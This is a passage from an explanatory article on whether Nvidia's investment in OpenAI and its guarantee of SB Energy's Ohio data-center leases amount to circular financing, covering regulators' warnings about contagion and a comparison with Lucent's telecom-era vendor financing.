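SB Energy's part in the loop is weaker because it will spend Nvidia's investment on things like land, concrete and electrical equipment. Some money does circulate between SB Energy and OpenAI, its tenant, since each has agreed to buy from the other and OpenAI owns shares and warrants in SB Energy. SoftBank was also once an Nvidia shareholder, but it sold its shares in late 2025, as Axios noted in July.

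The guarantee does not move money from Nvidia to OpenAI and back, but it does save OpenAI money. At the earlier illustrative interest rates of 6% and 9%, the saving on $66 billion of loans would be nearly $1.5 billion a year, which SB Energy could pass on through lower rent. The actual saving is probably smaller, because Nvidia covers only part of the risk. OpenAI could spend the saving on chips, but each year's saving would pay for only about 1% of a $150 billion order.

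### From $100 billion to $30 billion

Nvidia's first plan for OpenAI was much more circular. In September 2025, the two companies announced a letter of intent for OpenAI to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt.

That is $10 billion per gigawatt. Based on Nvidia's Ohio estimate of $35 billion to $47 billion in hardware per gigawatt, Nvidia would have returned 21% to 29% of the purchase price to its customer in exchange for shares. The investment would have grown with the orders, so anyone judging demand for Nvidia's chips would have had to ask how much of it Nvidia was paying for.

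The letter never became a binding contract, and by early 2026 the plan had stalled. Nvidia instead put $30 billion into the $122 billion funding round that OpenAI completed that spring. This gave Nvidia an ordinary stake in OpenAI, reportedly without tying the money to chip deployments, so the arrangement was smaller and less circular than the one the letter had proposed.

However, Nvidia is no less exposed to OpenAI overall. It signed the Ohio guarantee in August 2026, and its investment and the guarantee's cap together come to $135 billion, more than the original 2025 plan. Nvidia has to pay most of that sum only if OpenAI fails, whereas under the 2025 plan it would have paid the most if OpenAI had kept growing.

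Amazon, which sells computing to OpenAI, agreed to invest up to $50 billion in the same round, and SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion. Together with Nvidia, they accounted for about nine-tenths of the money, and all three also do business with OpenAI or its landlord.

### What critics argue

In an article carried by interest.co.nz, Brian Judge describes how chipmakers invest in AI labs, which use the money to buy chips, while cloud companies fund the start-ups that rent their servers. Judge worries that this process feeds on itself, because orders raise the value of both supplier and customer, which makes it easier for both to raise money to pay for more orders. Each step can look sensible to the people taking it. But if orders slow, both companies lose value and find it harder to raise money, which reduces orders further.

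Axios focuses more on how the companies depend on each other. It writes that under such deals "everything's fine unless one of us has a problem", in which case both companies have one. This describes the Ohio guarantee better than Judge's account does, because it doesn't require any money to return to Nvidia.

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, argues in *Data Centers* (2026) that the way the data center industry finances its buildings increases debt and makes the risks harder to see, while the large cloud companies keep their credit ratings and high share valuations. Nvidia isn't a cloud company, but the Ohio deal is similar in that SB Energy's lenders can rely on Nvidia's credit for debt that Nvidia doesn't owe.

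The BIS study gives the best evidence that these loops are common. Frost and colleagues combined data on AI firms, their investment deals and their supply chains for 2021 to 2025. By value, 28.7% of AI firms' investments went to other AI firms. Of the investment AI firms received, 55.2% came from other AI firms.

They then checked which of these deals involved companies that also traded with each other. Those deals made up 16.1% of the total by number but 46.4% by value, so they were about four and a half times as large, on average, as the rest. If all the figures cover the same set of deals, about 13% of the money AI firms invested and about a quarter of the money they received was circular in this sense.

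Those shares are substantial, but most of the money still came from, or went to, companies outside such loops. The study measures investments, so it would not count a guarantee like the one in Ohio.

Frost and colleagues give two ordinary reasons for such deals. Companies need to secure critical inputs, and outsiders lack information. Both apply to Nvidia, which needs buildings with power and knows the labs' demand for computing better than a bank does. Frost and colleagues also conclude that the deals carry risks for the wider economy and make the industry more opaque.

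### Nvidia's answer

In the essay it published with the Ohio deal, Nvidia asks whether the arrangement is circular financing and answers, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." According to Hong, Huang also rejected the label and said Nvidia was "securing long-lived infrastructure".

This answers the claim about returning money fairly well. OpenAI's rent will go to SB Energy, which will use much of it to repay lenders. None of the rent will come back to Nvidia as revenue. If OpenAI pays on time, Nvidia won't put any cash into the leases either.

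But the reply covers only the lease, not the $30 billion investment or the chips, where the financing is actually circular. It also doesn't explain where OpenAI will get the money for rent. In the third quarter, revenue from customers covered about 48% of OpenAI's costs, and the rest had to come from investors, lenders and suppliers. If that were still true in 2028, those outside sources would cover about half the rent, and some of that money could be Nvidia's.

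Nvidia's essay is harder to reconcile with its denial on the question of inflated demand. Nvidia argues there that leading AI labs can't secure sites like this one without help, so by its own account, part of the demand for its chips in Ohio depends on its support. The demand can still be real, just as someone who needs a parent to co-sign a mortgage still wants the house and may well be able to pay for it. But a seller that co-signs for its own buyers has a reason to be optimistic about them, and its sales to them are weaker evidence about the market than sales to buyers with their own credit.

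The reply barely addresses contagion. Nvidia's guarantee covers the case where OpenAI doesn't pay the lease, so a promise that OpenAI will pay doesn't tell us what would happen if it didn't.

### How much of the demand could be artificial?

Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), writes in the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". This is more careful than calling the demand false, and it seems right for OpenAI.

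The Ohio deal can't have inflated any sales that Nvidia has already reported, because the first building won't need chips until about 2028. The $30 billion investment could have, but only to a limited degree. Nvidia's revenue for its current fiscal year should be around $420 billion. Even if OpenAI had spent the entire investment within the year on Nvidia hardware it wouldn't otherwise have bought, that would be about 7% of the total. Most of Nvidia's sales go to companies such as Microsoft and Google that can pay with their own profits.

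Forecasts are more vulnerable because several companies' figures depend on OpenAI's future income. Nvidia counts about $600 billion in possible sales for OpenAI's use through 2030. SB Energy reports a $430 billion data-center backlog, nearly all of it rent from OpenAI, and Oracle has contracts with OpenAI worth roughly $320 billion. If OpenAI's sales fell short, all three figures would be too high, yet an investor could easily read them as three separate signs of strong demand.

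OpenAI's customers are the main source of money from outside the group. By the earlier estimates, chip leases and rent for the nine buildings would together cost about $55 billion in the first year if all the chips arrived at once. That is slightly more than OpenAI's current annualized revenue, and OpenAI has many other costs, so it would need to grow a lot before its customers could pay for half the Ohio campus.

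That is possible in the time available, though OpenAI's recent slowdown makes it less likely. The wider industry faces the same problem on a larger scale. The consulting firm Bain & Company estimates that paying for the computing needed by 2030 will take about $2 trillion in new annual AI revenue, interest.co.nz reports. That is 40 times what OpenAI earns now.

The strongest evidence that the demand is real is that GPU rental prices rose in the first half of 2026. Customers don't usually pay more to rent old chips if nobody is using the new ones. However, some of those customers are AI companies spending investors' money, so the higher prices don't show that they can afford computing indefinitely.

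### How a failure could spread

If OpenAI stopped paying rent and abandoned the Ohio campus after the nine buildings had opened, SB Energy would lose the tenant behind almost all of its contracts. Nvidia could owe up to $105 billion under the guarantee, its $30 billion stake in OpenAI could become worthless, and its shares in SB Energy would fall. If Nvidia had to pay the full guarantee and lost both investments entirely, it would lose about $138 billion, not counting lost sales. SoftBank, which has also invested in OpenAI, would be poorly placed to rescue SB Energy, its subsidiary.

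Trouble could also start at Nvidia. If its profits fell sharply, lenders would trust its guarantee less and might refuse to finance the next building. OpenAI would then have less capacity to sell, even if it had paid all its bills.

Bankers call this wrong-way risk, meaning that a guarantor is most likely to be weak when it has to pay. A bank could avoid much of this risk by getting a guarantee from a company outside the AI industry, but few such companies could promise $105 billion, and fewer would have a reason to.

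Outside money makes contagion worse, though it weakens the other two claims. If Nvidia paid for everything in Ohio with its own cash, its shareholders would bear most of the losses. But banks, insurers and funds will provide most of the construction money, so losses above what Nvidia covers would reach them too.

The Fed has begun to measure these connections. Its November report was the first to include a section on debt in the data-center boom, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. The Fed looked at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Together, they had signed more than $1 trillion in leases that hadn't started and made more than $2 trillion in other commitments. These include residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which require a buyer to pay for an agreed amount even if it doesn't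 use it all.

That $3 trillion is almost four times the $800 billion in ordinary debt that the seven companies are expected to have by the end of the year, though the Fed warns against comparing the two directly. The $3 trillion includes guarantees that may never cost anything, and it counts payments due many years from now at their full amount. At a 6% rate, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 56 cents today. The published figures run through the second quarter, so the Ohio guarantee would add about 5% to the $2 trillion.

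Lichtenberg reports that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the debt that developers raise against such leases. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to a group that includes big technology companies, data-center developers, private credit funds and utilities. That figure is an upper limit on the banks' AI exposure, since a loan to a utility or to Microsoft could be quite safe even if AI spending collapsed.

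The Fed's numbers show how much the seven companies have promised, but not who would lose money on each promise. In August, the economist João Gomes argued that the leverage and exposures in AI financing were poorly understood (Gomes (2026), in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the 3 trillion AI boom*). Michael Barr, a Fed governor, similarly warned in November that opacity can deepen a sell-off because "it is hard to know where risk resides". The blacked-out payment formula in the Ohio deal is a small example of this opacity, because SB Energy's lenders can see it but people who lend to those lenders probably can't.

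Other institutions have reached similar conclusions. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) and expects stress to spread more easily as a result. The ECB attributes the opacity to interlinked ownership and to companies' commitments to fund and buy from one another. It doesn't think banks have large direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, but warns that losses could reach them through funds and other non-bank lenders. The Kansas City Fed's *Beyond Valuations* looks past short-term distortions in asset prices and warns that AI investment may bring significant long-term structural shifts.

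Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns* cites an International Monetary Fund (IMF) count of 14 deals, with $1.4 trillion in circular orders and $650 billion in loans. That is about $2.15 in orders for every dollar lent, so the customers would have to find more than half the money elsewhere. This could be reassuring if the rest came from their own sales, but less so if they haven't found it yet.

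These institutions have shown that the channels exist and are growing, but not that a collapse is likely. The Bank of England also found that market swings in 2026 had caused only limited spillovers. Still, 87% of the 23 professional investors the Fed surveyed in September and October named AI as a notable risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the May survey.

### The comparison with Lucent and Nortel

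The best-known precedent is the telecom boom of the late 1990s. New phone and internet companies needed equipment but had little money, so manufacturers lent them the money to buy it. Lucent, the largest American manufacturer, had promised its customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees by September 2000. Nortel, its Canadian competitor, had promised roughly $3 billion.

Winstar, a company that sold wireless broadband to businesses, became the most notorious case. Lucent agreed in 1998 to finance up to $2 billion of Winstar's purchases. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 owing Lucent more than $700 million. American courts later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to take equipment it didn't need so that Lucent could report higher sales.

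Lucent set aside more than $2 billion for bad debts and customer loans in its 2001 fiscal year, when it lost $16.2 billion. Nortel lost $27.3 billion in 2001, but much of that came from writing down companies it had bought during the boom. Unpaid customer loans were therefore a fairly small part of the damage at both companies. Falling sales and overpriced acquisitions did more harm, though the loans had helped make sales look sustainable.

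The next table compares Lucent in 2000 with Nvidia now. Nvidia's revenue and profit are its October-quarter figures multiplied by four.

| | Lucent, fiscal 2000 | Nvidia, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support promised to customers | $8.1 billion | $118 billion |
| Yearly revenue | About $34 billion | $463 billion |
| Support as a share of revenue | 24% | 25% |
| Yearly net income | About $1.2 billion | $261 billion |
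| Time needed to earn the full amount | Almost seven years | Between five and six months |

Nvidia and Lucent promised almost the same amount relative to their sales, but Nvidia's profit covers about fifteen times as much of its promises as Lucent's did. Lucent had only around $1.5 billion in cash, less than a fifth of what it had promised. Nvidia's cash and debt securities in July would have covered almost half of its current guarantees.

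Lucent lent customers money to buy Lucent equipment, while Nvidia's Ohio guarantee backs borrowing for buildings. Nvidia's support would be much more like Lucent's if it financed OpenAI's chips, as the companies reportedly discussed in July.

Another difference is how much of the new capacity people use. After the telecom boom, by most estimates, companies were using less than 5% of the fiber-optic cable they had laid, whereas GPUs seem to be in short supply, judging by their rental prices. The shortage is less reassuring for Ohio, because the campus won't be finished until 2032, and telecom companies also believed they were short of capacity until shortly before the crash.

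Nvidia's position is worse than Lucent's was in some ways. Lucent's loans went to many customers, while 89% of Nvidia's guarantees by value cover one. Lucent's customers still failed in large numbers, because they all depended on the same market. Unused fiber remained useful for decades, whereas a chip that sits idle for five years loses most of its value. The Ohio buildings and power lines should stay useful longer than the chips.

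The industry is also less dependent on debt than telecom companies were, but that is changing. 樊 reports that the Fed expects the pace of AI investment may soon exceed that of the 1990s telecom boom. The Fed also says the large cloud companies' strong cash flow had limited their need to borrow, at least until this year. Lichtenberg reports that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such borrowing now makes up about 31% of new investment-grade debt from nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6%.

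### What would count as evidence

| Claim | Facts that would support it | Facts that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Returning money | Nvidia lends OpenAI money for chips, or buys more OpenAI shares around the time of large orders | OpenAI pays for the Ohio chips from revenue or with loans that Nvidia doesn't back |
| Inflated demand | OpenAI leaves chips idle, delays taking buildings, or keeps ordering while its sales stay flat | OpenAI's customers cover a rising share of its costs, and GPU rents hold up as new sites open |
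| Contagion | Nvidia extends its guarantee before OpenAI has a strong credit rating, or the same lenders finance both buildings and chips | OpenAI earns a rating that ends the guarantee, or unrelated tenants sign up for part of the campus |

OpenAI's IPO prospectus could reveal more about whether the financing is circular than any other document, since it should show how much OpenAI spends with Nvidia, who its largest creditors are and how much its customers pay. Nvidia's delayed quarterly report should appear sooner and may give more detail on the guarantees outside Ohio. Nobody will know until at least 2028 how quickly OpenAI fills its first Ohio buildings, and by then SB Energy will probably have borrowed money for several more.
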